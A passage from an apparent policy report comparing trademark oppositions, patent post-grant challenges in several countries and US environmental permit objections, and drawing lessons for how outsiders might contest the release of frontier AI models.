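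The office screens each letter and forwards only the relevant evidence, without the letter itself or any arguments. The limit is normally ten items for each ground and 75 pages in total. Before the mark is published, the evidence only has to be relevant. In the 30 days after publication, it has to establish a prima facie case, meaning it would justify refusing the mark unless rebutted. *Letters of Protest*, from the trademark software company Alt Legal, explains that a letter does not extend the time for filing an opposition and that the office's decision on it is final. This is somewhat better than a tip line because evidence that meets the rules does reach the person making the decision, but the sender gets no hearing.

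The Trademark Modernization Act of 2020 added two ways to challenge existing registrations. Any person can petition for expungement if the owner has never used the mark on some of the registered goods, or for reexamination if the owner was not yet using it by the date the law required. Each petition costs $400 per class, and an expungement petition can't be filed until three years after registration. If the office takes up the petition, the case is between the office and the owner, so the petitioner doesn't have to pay for years of litigation. These petitions can be open to everyone partly because they concern a narrow factual question. It is easier to establish from documents whether a company ever sold dolls under a name than whether the name would confuse shoppers.

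### How often people object, and how long it takes

Oppositions are becoming more common. USPTO's *Fiscal year (FY) 2026* (2026) lists 7,650 in the year to September 2025, up 15% from the year before, and 6,327 in the next nine months. Applicants filed for more than 824,000 classes of goods and services in fiscal 2025, according to the USPTO, or about one opposition for every 108 classes. The share of published applications that were opposed was higher, because one application can cover several classes and many applications are never published.

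Very few cases end with a ruling. Shaw and Johnson report that in fiscal 2024, the Board decided only 187 oppositions and cancellations (the equivalent challenges to marks already registered), while 8,934 ended without a decision. Howard Katzenberg, founder of the trademark search company GleanMark, found in *Zara's Owner Wins on Summary Judgment as TTAB Contested Filings Rise 5.5%* (2026) that 2,537 such cases ended between April and June 2026. In 1,284 of them (50.6%), the applicant or owner never answered and lost by default. The Board ruled on the merits in 29. Most of the others presumably ended in a settlement or withdrawal.

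Cases that go to a decision took an average of 163 weeks from start to finish in fiscal 2025, with a median of 142. The judges took only about 14 of those weeks on average, counting from when a case was ready for decision. The rest went mainly on pleadings, discovery, evidence, briefs and pauses for settlement talks. The Board decided just four cases under its accelerated procedure that year, and those averaged 102 weeks. By comparison, the office took 11.7 months on average to process an application.

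### The complaint about large brand owners

Critics accuse some large companies of trademark bullying, or using weak objections to wear down small businesses. A small bakery might pay $350 to apply for a mark in one class and then face an opposition that could last three years. Even if the bakery won, the Board could not make the other side pay the bakery's legal fees. Changing the name might therefore be cheaper than defending it, even against a weak objection.

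Brand owners reply that they have to object, because letting others use similar names may make their own marks less distinctive and harder to defend. An early opposition may also spare both sides a more expensive infringement lawsuit after the bakery has opened ten shops.

The default figures fit either account. Some applicants who never answer may be giving up under pressure, while others may have dropped the product or never had a good claim to the name. Counts of filings by well-known companies don't show which account is right either. According to GleanMark's *TTAB in Q1 2026* (2026), Apple and Google together filed eight oppositions in March 2026, and all opposers filed about 2,050 that quarter. We can infer little from those figures about how many of the rest came from other large companies, or how many had merit.

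### What would carry over to AI

Under *Curtin*, standing can depend on the ground for objecting. Under the trademark rules Curtin relied on, the competitor may object but the customer may not. A law meant to prevent catastrophic harm from AI could reverse that. It would protect the hospital network's interest in its patients' safety, but not the competitor's interest in selling more subscriptions.

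The proximate-cause test would be harder to borrow. The hospital network's infusion pumps would fail only if somebody chose to misuse the model, so a developer could argue that the network's harm was as indirect as Curtin's. Much of the danger from a frontier model depends on what other people do with it. A law that kept the test would need to specify that harm from foreseeable misuse counts. It would also need to recognize, as Plager did, that an injury can be real even if millions share it. Otherwise, a risk to the whole population might leave nobody entitled to object.

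Something like a letter of protest might be enough for the university group, which wants officials to see its biology results but may not want to spend three years as a party to a case. A narrow factual claim, such as that a developer never ran a test it reported, could work like expungement, where anyone can submit the evidence and the agency takes over from there.

Private settlement is a worse fit for model releases. A trademark dispute is mostly between two businesses, and if they agree to share a name, the public usually loses little. But if the rival AI company objected to the release on safety grounds and then withdrew in exchange for a cheap computing contract, the flaw in the safeguards would remain. An agency would need the power to keep investigating after the objector withdrew.

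The stay would also do far more damage, because a developer could not sell a model whose release was on hold, whereas UTH could sell dolls while it waited for its registration. At the Board's median pace, an objection to Fable 5 would still be pending more than two years after Fable 5.2 came out.

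## What does patent law show about objecting before or after approval?

A trademark opposition delays registration, but the main challenges to a US patent come after the grant, and the patent stays in force while they are pending. A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention, usually until 20 years after the application. Examiners should refuse a patent on anything that is already known or that a specialist would find obvious, but they have limited time for each application and can miss earlier work. Some countries let outsiders point out such mistakes before the grant, some after it, and a few at both stages.

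### Post-grant review in the United States

Under the U.S. Code's *Post-Grant Review* (2011), anyone except a patent's owner can petition for review of the patent within nine months of its grant. The petitioner needs no stake in the outcome. The petition must name the real parties behind it and give grounds and evidence against each claim (a numbered statement defining what the patent covers) that it challenges. Petitioners can use almost any ground on which a court could hold a patent invalid, such as that the invention was obvious or that the patent doesn't explain how to make it.

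After the owner has had a chance to respond, the director of the USPTO has three months to decide whether to "institute", or begin, a full review. The petition must either show that at least one challenged claim is more likely than not unpatentable, assuming nobody rebuts the evidence, or raise an unsettled legal question that matters to other patents. The director can still refuse a petition that meets this threshold, for instance because the office has already considered the same arguments. Nobody can appeal the director's decision.

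Judges of the Patent Trial and Appeal Board (the patent board) then hear the case. The owner can propose narrower claims, and either side can have an oral hearing. The petitioner must prove that a claim is more likely than not unpatentable. The board has a year to decide, or 18 months if there is good cause.

If a challenger files on the last day of the nine-month window, the owner normally gets three months to respond, the director takes up to three more, and the board takes twelve. The ruling could therefore come 27 months after the grant, and the owner could enforce the patent throughout. If the owner sues an infringer within three months of the grant, the court can't delay considering a preliminary injunction on the grounds that someone has requested a review. Either side can appeal the ruling to the Federal Circuit, although the court might refuse to hear a challenger that has suffered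 no injury. The office cancels claims only after the appeals are over.

Once a review reaches a final decision, the challenger cannot attack the same claim again, at the patent office or in court, on any ground that it raised or reasonably could have raised in the review. This bar, called estoppel, also applies to the parties behind the challenger, but to nobody else. If the two sides settle before the decision, there is no estoppel, but the board can still finish the review without a challenger.

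### Why most challengers wait

Few people use the nine-month window for post-grant review. According to the USPTO's *PTAB Trial Statistics* (2025), only 72 of the 1,433 petitions filed in the year to September 2025 were for this review. The office grants more than 300,000 patents a year.

The other 1,361 petitions were for inter partes review, which becomes available once the nine months and any post-grant review are over. The grounds are narrower, because a challenger can argue only that the invention was not new or was obvious, using only earlier patents and printed publications. The challenger must show a "reasonable likelihood" of defeating at least one claim, a slightly lower threshold than in post-grant review. A company that the patent owner has sued for infringement must file within a year of receiving the complaint.

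Most companies have little reason to study a new patent until somebody accuses them of infringing it, which may be years after the grant. An early challenge is also risky, because a company that loses a post-grant review is barred from making nearly all its arguments against the patent if the owner later sues. A contest window for AI could go unused for similar reasons. The hospital network might discover the problem with its infusion pumps only after its staff had worked with the model for months. If a failed early objection barred it from raising better evidence later, its lawyers might advise it to wait.

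Outsiders can also send a patent examiner documents before a patent is granted, with a short explanation of why each one matters. This resembles a trademark letter of protest, though the sender can say more about the evidence. The sender gets no hearing. The deadline is usually six months after the application's publication or the examiner's first rejection, whichever is later. The European Patent Office (EPO) accepts similar submissions. According to the EPO's *Annual Review 2025*, a 2024 study found that the office needed to handle them more consistently.

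### Opposition after the grant in Europe

Anyone can oppose a European patent within nine months of its grant. Opponents do not have to pass a threshold test before the case begins, and they can generally act for someone else without saying who. Opponents who lose can still challenge the patent in court. As in the United States, the European Patent Office can continue a case after the opponent withdraws.

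Oppositions took an average of 19.1 months in 2025, and 3,335 were pending at the end of the year, according to the EPO. Either side can then appeal. Reddie & Grose's *EPO Board of Appeal Activity* (2026) reported that about 60% of appeals in two-sided cases succeeded at least in part in 2025. Trained specialists evidently disagree often about whether the same patent should stand, though the figure doesn't mean that 60% of all opposition decisions were wrong, because the losing side chooses whether to appeal.

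### Opposition before the grant in India

India lets anyone oppose a patent application after its publication and before the grant. A "person interested" can also oppose the patent for a year after the grant. While the application is pending, the applicant can sell its product but can't sue for infringement. Once it has the patent, it can sue and claim damages going back to publication.

In 2019, two tuberculosis survivors, Nandita Venkatesan of India and Phumeza Tisile of South Africa, used this procedure to oppose a patent application by Janssen, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson. Both had lost their hearing as a side effect of older treatments. Janssen's main patent on bedaquiline, a drug for resistant tuberculosis, was due to expire in July 2023. The new patent, on a salt form of the drug, could have kept generic versions off the Indian market until 2027. A network of people living with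 HIV also opposed the application.

The Indian office rejected the application in March 2023, in part because it found the salt form obvious. Indian manufacturers could then sell generics once the main patent expired. In August, the Global Drug Facility, which buys tuberculosis medicines for many countries, announced price cuts of up to 55%. The opposition was one cause, but Johnson & Johnson was also under heavy public pressure and had agreed in July to let the facility supply generics to many countries.

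Venkatesan and Tisile had no competing drug to sell, so a rule like the one in *Curtin* might have kept them out. Objecting before the patent was granted also helped them, because Janssen had no second patent to enforce during the four years their opposition took. If the office had granted the patent first and cancelled it four years later, patients might have had to wait for generics while the case went on.

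### Why Japan moved opposition to after the grant

Until 1996, Japan also heard objections before granting a patent. The patent office published each application that its examiners were ready to approve, and anyone had three months to object. Several competitors could oppose the same application, and the office dealt with their objections one at a time, so a valuable patent could be delayed for years. The delay hurt the applicant because the patent's term kept running.

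US companies complained that Japanese rivals were using oppositions to delay their patents. In a 1994 agreement with the US government, Japan promised to allow oppositions only after it had granted a patent, and to handle multiple oppositions together. China had made a similar change in 1993, and South Korea followed in 1997.

Japan later overcorrected. In 2004, it abolished its separate opposition procedure, expecting challengers to use invalidation trials, which are more like lawsuits. Many of the people who had filed oppositions did not switch to these more demanding trials. In 2015, Japan brought back post-grant opposition, open to anyone for six months.

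### How many mistakes do challenges correct?

In Europe, opponents challenge a small share of patents and often win. Carlick (2018), in *Testing the waters*, reported that opponents challenged 3.7% of patents granted in 2017. The EPO issued 4,070 opposition decisions that year, of which 27% revoked the patent and 73% upheld it, either as granted or in a narrower form. At those rates, opposition would eliminate about one European patent in 100.

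The US success rate is much higher among petitions that reach a final decision than among all challenged claims. In fiscal 2025, the patent board issued final decisions on 387 petitions. It rejected all the claims at issue in 65% of them, some in 19% and none in 16%. Many petitions never reach a final decision, because the office refuses to start a review or the parties settle. Of the 22,524 claims challenged in cases ending that year, the board found 22% unpatentable.

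Even the lower figure is weak evidence about patents in general. The USPTO's *Revision to Rules of Practice Before the Patent Trial and Appeal Board* (2025) estimates that a petition for inter partes review takes 120 hours to prepare, or about $54,000 at its hourly rate. Few people would spend that on a patent that was worthless or looked unbeatable. The patents that drew the most European oppositions in 2025 were for two blockbuster drugs, Entresto for heart failure and Jardiance for diabetes, according to Mewburn Ellis' *Most opposed patents of 2025*.

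The EPO's internal auditors check a sample of granted patents that they, rather than competitors, select. In 2025, they found problems affecting validity in 11.2% of the sample. By comparison, opposition decisions in 2017 revoked 27% of the contested patents and narrowed others. Internal auditors may be more lenient than a competitor's lawyers, so 11.2% isn't a reliable error rate for all patents. But since opponents contest so few patents, the audit does suggest that most mistakes go unchallenged.

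The same selection effect would arise with AI. If objectors won half their cases against frontier models, that would not mean half of all releases were unsafe. Objectors might concentrate on the most popular models, or on developers that publish enough to criticize. But there are few enough frontier releases that an agency could check them all, which no patent office could do with patents.

### Speculators, extortion and stand-ins

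In 2015, the hedge fund manager Kyle Bass helped set up the Coalition for Affordable Drugs, which filed more than 30 petitions against drug patents. Bass was betting against the shares of some of the companies that owned the patents. Acorda's shares fell by almost 10% on the day the coalition filed its first petition, which concerned Acorda's multiple sclerosis drug.

Another target, Celgene, asked the patent board to punish the coalition for abusing the process. The board refused, reasoning that Congress had not reserved these reviews for competitors and that a profit motive did not in itself make a petition abusive. Some of the petitions had merit. The board rejected nearly all the claims of two Celgene patents on a system for distributing dangerous drugs safely, and the Federal Circuit affirmed in 2019. The board upheld four Acorda patents in March 2017, but later that month a federal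 court held the same four invalid in Acorda's case against generic drug makers.

OpenSky Industries behaved much worse. In March 2021, a Texas jury ordered Intel to pay VLSI about $2.2 billion for infringing two patents. The patent board had earlier refused Intel's petitions against those patents, mainly because a trial was approaching. OpenSky was founded a few weeks after the verdict and filed petitions that largely copied Intel's. When the board agreed to review one patent, OpenSky offered to help its own case fail if VLSI paid it.

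Kathi Vidal, then the director of the USPTO, ruled in 2022 that OpenSky had abused the process. The office later ordered OpenSky to pay more than $400,000 of VLSI's legal fees. But Vidal let the case continue. Intel, which had already joined it, took over the lead, and in 2023 the board found the challenged claims unpatentable. If Vidal had ended the review to punish OpenSky, VLSI would have kept those claims. An AI agency could likewise sanction a blackmailer who reports a genuine safety flaw and still investigate the flaw.

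India has had a problem with people filing patent oppositions on behalf of someone else. Any number of people can oppose a patent before it is granted, so a competitor can recruit stand-ins to file one after another. In 2020, the Bombay High Court ruled against Dhaval Diyora, one of a series of opponents to an application by the drug company Pharmazz, and criticized the practice of lending one's name to delay a patent. In 2024, India introduced a fee for these oppositions and began requiring an official to screen each one before the applicant has to respond. The procedure remains open to patients, but stand-ins can still use it if someone else pays the fee and their arguments pass the screening.

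### How the US restricted access in 2025 and 2026

US officials have recently gone much further to limit repeated challenges. The USPTO argues that even a strong patent becomes unreliable if enough people can challenge it. In its example, a patent that 70% of experienced practitioners would uphold has a 70% chance of surviving one fresh review but only a 49% chance of surviving two (0.7 × 0.7).

This calculation assumes that the second reviewer decides independently of the first. Two reviewers who see much the same evidence will tend to agree, so the real drop should be smaller. Repeated reviews also give the office more chances to catch a mistake, but they burden owners. About 54% of petitions since the system began were one of several against the same patent. C4IP's *Revision to Rules of Practice Before the PTAB* (2026), from an advocacy group that supports the restrictions, points out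 that an owner who wins can still face a new challenge from an unrelated party.

In 2025, the US patent office changed how it decides whether to review a granted patent, though Congress had not changed the law. According to RPX's *PTAB Institution Rates Dropped in 2025 Amid Discretionary Denial Expansion*, acting director Coke Morgan Stewart withdrew guidance in February that had limited discretionary denials, which are refusals to begin a review for reasons other than the merits. In March, she began handling requests for such denials herself. One of her new reasons for denial was "settled expectations", which counts against challenges to patents that have been in force for a long time. In October, her successor, John Squires, took over all decisions on whether to begin a review.

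The number of reviews fell quickly, as the following figures from USPTO's *PTAB Trial Statistics* (2026) show.

| Fiscal year | Petitions granted a review | Petitions denied | Share granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 740 | 347 | 68% |
| 2025 | 616 | 619 | 50% |
| 2026 (October to June) | 314 | 509 | 38% |

Kass (2026), in *Squires' Institution Flips Are Increasing Uncertainty At PTAB*, counted 24 cases in which Squires let a petition through to consideration of its merits but later decided he should have refused it on discretionary grounds.

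The most recent figures look better for challengers. Squires and Duffy (2026) wrote in *Returning Merits-Based Considerations to PTAB*, a memo to the patent board's judges, that discretionary denials had fallen from about 60% of petitions in June 2025 to 15% in September 2026. They presented this as evidence that parties had adapted to the director's criteria. From November 16, judges again decide whether a petition is strong enough, but only after the director has had the chance to refuse it.

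People adapted partly by filing fewer petitions. Unified Patents, a company that files patent challenges itself, counted 106 petitions between July and September 2026, down from 354 in the same months of 2025. The office granted 57% of the requests for inter partes review that it decided in that quarter, but that was only 55 reviews, or about 18 a month. In fiscal 2024, it started about 62 reviews a month of both kinds. Access to review can therefore fall sharply even when the success rate rises.

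Some challengers switched to ex parte reexamination, in which anyone can ask the office to reexamine a patent but has little role afterward. Even so, Unified Patents found that total filings across the three procedures fell by 27% between the first nine months of 2025 and the same period of 2026. These counts don't measure how many of the missing challenges would have exposed a bad patent and how many would have wasted the owner's money.

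The judges did gain time for other work, such as hearing appeals from applicants whose patents an examiner has refused. The wait for those decisions fell from about 28 months in May 2025 to just over nine months in April 2026, according to IPWatchdog's *USPTO Stats Show IPR Institution Rate Has Plummeted by 43%* (2026).

The USPTO has also proposed making some of the limits permanent. The rule it proposed in October 2025 would bar inter partes review of claims that had already survived certain earlier challenges, even challenges brought by someone else, except in extraordinary circumstances. It would also require petitioners to give up arguing in other forums that the invention was obvious or not new. The rule was still not final a year later, when McDermott (2026) reported on a campaign to finalize it in *Innovation Alliance Pushes for Trump Admin to Finalize Proposed PTAB Changes*.

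If an official can refuse any petition filed during an AI contest window, with no appeal, the right to petition can become little more than a way to send in tips. Congress could guard against that by listing the permitted reasons for refusal and letting objectors appeal. But appeals would add delay, and an agency with too few technical staff would still need some way to turn down repetitive objections.

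### When a late challenge still works

Japan could move opposition to after the grant because a patent office can undo a patent. Cancelling a patent prevents it from doing further harm, because competitors are then free to use the invention and pending infringement suits based on the cancelled claims fail. It doesn't fully repair the harm already done. Companies usually can't recover money they have paid under a final judgment, and patients who went without a drug aren't compensated.

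The developer of a hosted model can similarly fix its safeguards or withdraw it for everyone. Anthropic took Fable 5 offline within hours of the government's order. If the hospital network proved its case a month after launch, the developer could stop the model from producing more attack code for the pumps, but it could not erase code that users had already saved, or undo an attack. A challenge after release therefore works best for harms that build up slowly, or when someone can restrict the model while the case is pending. An agency that borrowed the patent timetable would probably still be too late, because the developer could replace the model before the nine-month filing window closed.

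A release of open weights can't be cancelled the way a patent can, because people keep the copies they have downloaded. An objection has to succeed before publication, so the Indian approach fits better than the American one. It would need safeguards against the abuses that led Japan to change course, and these could include a single combined hearing for all objectors and a firm deadline for the decision. The case for those limits is stronger than it was in Japan, because a developer would have to hold back its model until the decision, while a patent applicant could sell its product as it waited.

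Delay can also make a hosted model harder to withdraw, even though the developer can still turn it off. By the time an objection succeeds, another hospital may have built its triage system on the model and could reasonably argue that withdrawing it would endanger its own patients.

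## How do objections to environmental permits work, and how much do they delay?

Americans who object to a polluting project can use several federal procedures. An agency must respond to comments on an environmental impact statement and must decide petitions against an air pollution permit. An appeal to the Environmental Appeals Board can stop a company from building while the appeal is pending. Most of the evidence on delay comes from lawsuits that follow environmental impact statements, though people who complain about delay often treat all these procedures as one.

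### Comments on environmental impact statements

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which took effect in 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of projects they build, fund or approve. If the effects are likely to be significant, the agency writes an environmental impact statement, which must also consider alternatives. Agencies have traditionally published a draft, invited comments from anyone, and answered the significant ones in the final version.

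Commenters cannot veto a project. Completing a NEPA review neither grants nor denies approval, according to the Congressional Research Service's *H.R. 4776, Standardizing Permitting and Expediting Economic Development Act (SPEED Act)*. Under NEPA, an agency can approve a mine that it expects to damage a river as long as it has studied the damage first, though another law might forbid the mine. Under a similar AI law, an agency could agree with the hospital network's finding and still approve the model.

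The duty to answer comments matters because objectors can sue. NEPA has no general provision for lawsuits, so most challengers rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)*. Until December 2026, they had up to six years to sue. A judge who found the review inadequate could cancel the approval or halt construction while the agency redid the work. An agency that ignored a good comment therefore risked the whole project. But an agency could safely give one answer to thousands of letters making the same point, including machine-written ones.

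### Petitions against operating permits

Under Title V of the Clean Air Act, large sources of air pollution need an operating permit, which brings together all the federal air rules that apply to them. State and local agencies issue most of these permits. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reviews them, and if it doesn't object, anyone can petition it to do so.

EPA (2020) set out the steps in the objection process in an order on a petition about Bullseye Glass, an Oregon manufacturer. Suppose a state publishes a draft permit for a similar factory on March 1 and takes about a month to answer the comments.

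| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 1 | The state publishes the draft and opens a 30-day comment period |
| March 31 | Comments close |
| May 3 | The state sends the proposed permit and its written answers to the EPA |
| June 17 | The EPA's 45-day review ends without an objection |
| August 16 | The 60-day window for petitions closes |
| October 15 | The EPA must rule on a petition filed on the last day |

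Under the U.S. Code's *Section 7661d*, the petition can raise only objections that someone made "with reasonable specificity" during the comment period. A neighbor who commented only that the factory would poison the town could not later argue that the permit should have required a monitor on one furnace, unless someone else had already said so. This stops objectors from saving their best argument for later and gives the state a chance to fix the permit itself. Exceptions apply if it was impracticable to raise the objection earlier or if the grounds for it arose afterward. People contesting a model release would probably need these exceptions often, because many of a model's weaknesses are discovered through use.

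If the petitioner shows that the permit violates the Clean Air Act, the EPA must object. If the EPA denies the petition, the petitioner can challenge the denial in a federal appeals court. But under the U.S. Code, a petition does not postpone a permit that the state has already issued. In the example, the state could issue the permit on June 18 and the factory could operate under it while the petition is pending. Title V is the closest of these procedures to the petition model.

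The EPA often takes much longer than 60 days to answer a petition. In 2016, the National Law Review reported that the agency "routinely misses" the deadline and had a sizable backlog. That April, the environmental group Sierra Club petitioned against Utah's permit for the Hunter coal-fired power plant. The EPA denied the petition in October 2017, about 18 months later. In July 2020, a federal appeals court rejected the EPA's reasoning and sent the petition back for another decision. One case doesn't establish the average delay, but it shows that the deadline doesn't guarantee a prompt answer. If the EPA misses it, the petitioner's main remedy is to sue for an answer.

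The EPA's *Revisions to the Petition Provisions of the Title V Permitting Program* (2020) made states answer significant comments in writing before the federal review, partly so that fewer petitions would succeed just because the record was incomplete. Under a similar rule for AI, the developer would have to answer the hospital network before the agency reviewed the release, so the agency could start with the points on which the two still disagreed.

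### Appeals that suspend a construction permit

A company often needs a separate permit to build a large new source of air pollution. If the EPA issues this permit, or a state issues it on the EPA's behalf, objectors can appeal to the Environmental Appeals Board, a tribunal inside the agency. States that run their own approved programs have their own appeal processes.

To appeal, an objector generally must have commented on the draft permit or spoken at a public hearing, and must file within 30 days after the agency gives notice of the final permit. The appeal must identify a clear error of fact or law, or an important question of policy or discretion that the board should review. An appeal automatically stays a permit for a new plant, so the company can't start construction while the appeal is pending.

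Appeals to the EPA's Environmental Appeals Board delayed Shell's plans to drill for oil in the Arctic. The EPA issued air permits for Shell's drilling ship in spring 2010, and Alaska Native and environmental groups appealed. In December, the board sent the permits back, in part because the EPA had not properly considered the effect of short-term nitrogen dioxide pollution on Alaska Native communities. Shell cancelled its 2011 drilling plans. The EPA issued revised permits in September 2011, and the board rejected the remaining appeals in January 2012. Shell lost at least one short Arctic drilling season while the appeals led to a closer review of the pollution.

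In December 2011, before the board had finished, Congress moved responsibility for air permits in those waters to the Interior Department. An AI developer that lost months to an automatic stay would have just as strong a motive to ask Congress for a different regulator.

The Interior Department also has an appeals board that can suspend an approval after a first look at the merits. Law360's *Interior Board Stays BLM Data Center Approval In Nevada* reports that the board suspended approval of the first data center on federal land. It found that environmental groups were likely to show a NEPA violation, because officials had relied on a review written for a solar power plant. Considering the merits first is a more selective way to stop a project. The hospital network might pass that test within days by demonstrating working attack code, but someone with a general worry about more capable models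 would probably fail it.

### How often opponents sue

Estimates of the risk of a lawsuit vary widely. In *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects*, Bennon and Wilson (2023) studied 355 major projects that completed a federal environmental study between 2010 and 2018, and found that 28% faced lawsuits before development. In *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden*, Ruple and Race reviewed 1,499 court opinions spanning 13 years and estimated that opponents challenged one in 450 NEPA decisions.

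Both figures can be right. Federal agencies make a huge number of minor decisions under NEPA, such as replacing a culvert, and people rarely sue over them. Bennon and Wilson looked at pipelines, highways, power plants and other large projects, which are more likely to have determined opponents. A frontier model release is rare, expensive and controversial, so their figure is probably the better guide to how often someone would object if they had the right.

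Renewable energy projects also face lawsuits. *Taking Green Energy Projects to Court*, from the research institute Resources for the Future, covers solar and wind projects of more than 20 megawatts and builds on a catalog of projects that completed NEPA review between 2009 and 2023. Opponents challenged nearly a third of the solar projects and half of the wind projects that went through a full environmental impact statement, according to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026). The challenged projects took 53 months to reach operation, compared with 38 months for the others.

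The 15-month difference is a rough indication of delay, but the lawsuits may not have caused all of it. Opponents are more likely to sue over a solar farm in the habitat of a rare tortoise, and such a farm might have taken longer even without a lawsuit because of extra surveys or layout changes.

### How long the lawsuits take

The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favors permitting reform, studied the 387 federal appeals court decisions in National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) cases from 2013 to 2022, about 39 a year. According to its report, *Understanding NEPA Litigation*, agencies won about 80% of the cases, and an average of 4.2 years passed between publication of the environmental review and the end of the appeal. For energy projects, according to Joule Post, the average was 3.9 years and agencies won 71% of cases.

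Most of the plaintiffs were environmental organizations. The Breakthrough Institute's *NEPA Nightmares* attributes most of the most contentious clean energy cases to a small set of national groups. These groups may be using the courts to pursue their own agenda, or people who live near a project may turn to them because they can rarely afford years of litigation themselves.

Projects were not necessarily held up for all of the 3.9 years that the institute describes as delay. The period starts before anyone has sued, and under the old law a plaintiff could wait years to do so. Unless a judge stopped the work, the agency or company could often proceed during the case, though lenders might be reluctant to finance the project.

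The sample also omits the many cases that settled or ended without an appeal. *Collecting useful data on NEPA*, a post on the law blog Legal Planet, points out that most NEPA lawsuits begin in a district court and that appeals are a second stage. Including the missing cases would probably shorten the average, since appealed cases usually take longer. The effect on the agencies' success rate is harder to predict.

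The Breakthrough Institute responded with a larger study, *The Procedural Hangover*, which covers more than 1,400 cases in district and appeals courts and found that forest management accounted for most of the lawsuits. Legal Planet's *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA’s Impact* (2025) called the study an improvement but objected that its conclusions and policy recommendations ignored limitations that the study itself acknowledged.

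Agencies have continued to win most appeals. NAEP, an association of environmental professionals, counted 32 substantive appeals court decisions in 2025, of which agencies won 22 outright and lost three, with mixed results in six. Agencies' wins often come years after they finished their reviews, which supports the complaint that litigation burdens many lawful projects. But this doesn't show whether those projects would have been as good if nobody had been able to sue.

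### What the court records leave out

An agency that expects a lawsuit may do better work. If it moves a road out of a wetland after reading the comments and nobody sues, a study of litigation won't count the improvement. A company might also withdraw a bad proposal because it expects to lose in court. Ruple and Race found that the more time agencies spent preparing an environmental impact statement, the less likely opponents were to challenge it. That may be because careful preparation prevents lawsuits, or because agencies spend less time on the kinds of projects that attract them.

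Some of the effects left out of these estimates would make the burden look larger. *High Litigation Rates for Energy Projects* (2023) quotes Bennon and Wilson's observation that judges defer less to an agency on topics that its study left out. Opponents therefore look for omissions, and agencies "study everything" to protect themselves. This adds months before any lawsuit is filed, even on projects that no one ends up challenging. A developer might also decide not to propose a power line because the risk of litigation makes it too expensive to finance.

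The same problem would make an AI contest window hard to evaluate. A developer might fix the pump safeguard before launch because it expected the hospital network to object, and the official record would show one fewer objection. It might also produce a 2,000-page safety report in which the useful biology results are hard to find. Counting objections and rulings would measure neither effect. An agency would have to compare what developers tested and changed before and after the window was introduced, and even then it would have trouble separating the window's effect from other changes in AI.

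### *Seven County* and the scope of review

The Supreme Court tried to discourage excessive study in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin after a review of more than 3,600 pages. The D.C. Circuit appeals court rejected the approval, largely because the board had not looked closely enough at the extra drilling the railway would encourage and the refining of the oil elsewhere. The Supreme Court reversed the appeals court 8–0 on May 29, 2025, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Landmark Supreme Court Decision Limits NEPA Review Scope*.

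The majority held that courts should defer substantially to agencies on what to study and in how much detail. The board also did not have to analyze the effects of separate drilling and refining projects it did not regulate. According to Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*, the Court added that a judge does not always have to cancel an approval while the agency corrects an inadequate review.

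The Cato Institute's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* welcomed the ruling, arguing that some lower courts had turned a procedural duty into "a powerful tool to defeat major infrastructure projects". The review ran to 3,600 pages, so it is hard to call it hasty. But the railway's main purpose was to move oil, and a review that ignores what happens to the oil leaves out most of the project's effect on the climate, which was a large part of why people objected.

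A similar rule for AI could leave misuse out of the review. But the railway board had no authority over oil wells, while an AI agency might have authority over the safeguards that make misuse harder. Congress could require the agency to consider any misuse that those safeguards could reduce. Because courts would defer to the agency, the university group would still have difficulty winning a lawsuit over the agency's reading of a biology test. The group would have a better chance of persuading the agency's own scientists beforehand.

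### The permitting changes of 2025 and 2026

The White House's Council on Environmental Quality withdrew its government-wide NEPA regulations in 2025, leaving each agency to follow its own. Some agencies, including the Interior Department, then made it optional to publish a draft environmental impact statement for comment. In December, the House passed the SPEED Act by 221 votes to 196, as ENR's *Federal Permitting* reported. The bill would have let a court that found a NEPA violation order the agency to correct it within 180 days, but not cancel the approval or stop the project.

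Congress adopted much of this approach a year later in the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which President Trump signed on December 3, 2026. According to Joule Post, the law makes four main changes to NEPA lawsuits:

- Opponents have 150 days to sue, rather than up to six years.
- They must have raised the issue during the public comment period, and must allege direct harm.
- A court that finds a flawed review can only send it back to the agency, and the project may continue during the correction.
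- A possible NEPA violation is no longer enough on its own for a preliminary injunction, an order stopping the project while the case is pending.

CBS News' *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform law* (2026) reports that unions and the clean energy industry supported the law, while environmental and tribal groups opposed it. Supporters mainly argue that developers need to know when they can safely build. The Institute for Progress' *Breaking the NEPA Litigation Doom Loop* argues that uncertainty about whether a lawsuit will come, how long it will last and whether it will halt construction raises financing costs and discourages marginal projects.

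Sankar (2026), of the environmental law group Earthjustice, makes the main argument against the law in *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA*. He contends that without meaningful remedies NEPA will be virtually impossible to enforce, especially against officials acting in bad faith. An agency that wanted a pipeline built quickly could publish a poor review, lose the lawsuit, and then correct the review while the company finished the pipeline.

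The shorter deadline is easier to defend than the limit on remedies. An opponent who has already commented usually knows enough to sue within 150 days, so the deadline mostly reduces waiting. Limiting the remedy doesn't speed up the court's decision. It reduces the burden on lawful projects, but it does so by letting unlawful ones go ahead too. A law could instead keep the short deadline and allow a stay when a judge thinks the objector is likely to win and the damage would be irreversible.

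That choice would matter even more for an open-weight release, because correcting the review would not recall copies people had already downloaded. If only people who had commented earlier could sue, the law would need to guarantee a comment period before release, which neither the FRONTIER Act nor SB 53 does.

### The turbines that power Grok

xAI, now part of SpaceX, trains its Grok models at data centers in and around Memphis, Tennessee. It has powered the data centers partly with gas turbines, which emit smog-forming pollutants. In July 2025, after considering public comments, the local health department permitted 15 turbines at the first Memphis site, where xAI had already been using turbines for about a year.

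The dispute then spread to Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI installed turbines for a second data center, Colossus 2. *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims* (Jones, 2026) reports that the civil rights group NAACP and its Mississippi branch sued in April 2026, alleging that xAI and a subsidiary built and operated 27 turbines there without air permits or the best available pollution controls.

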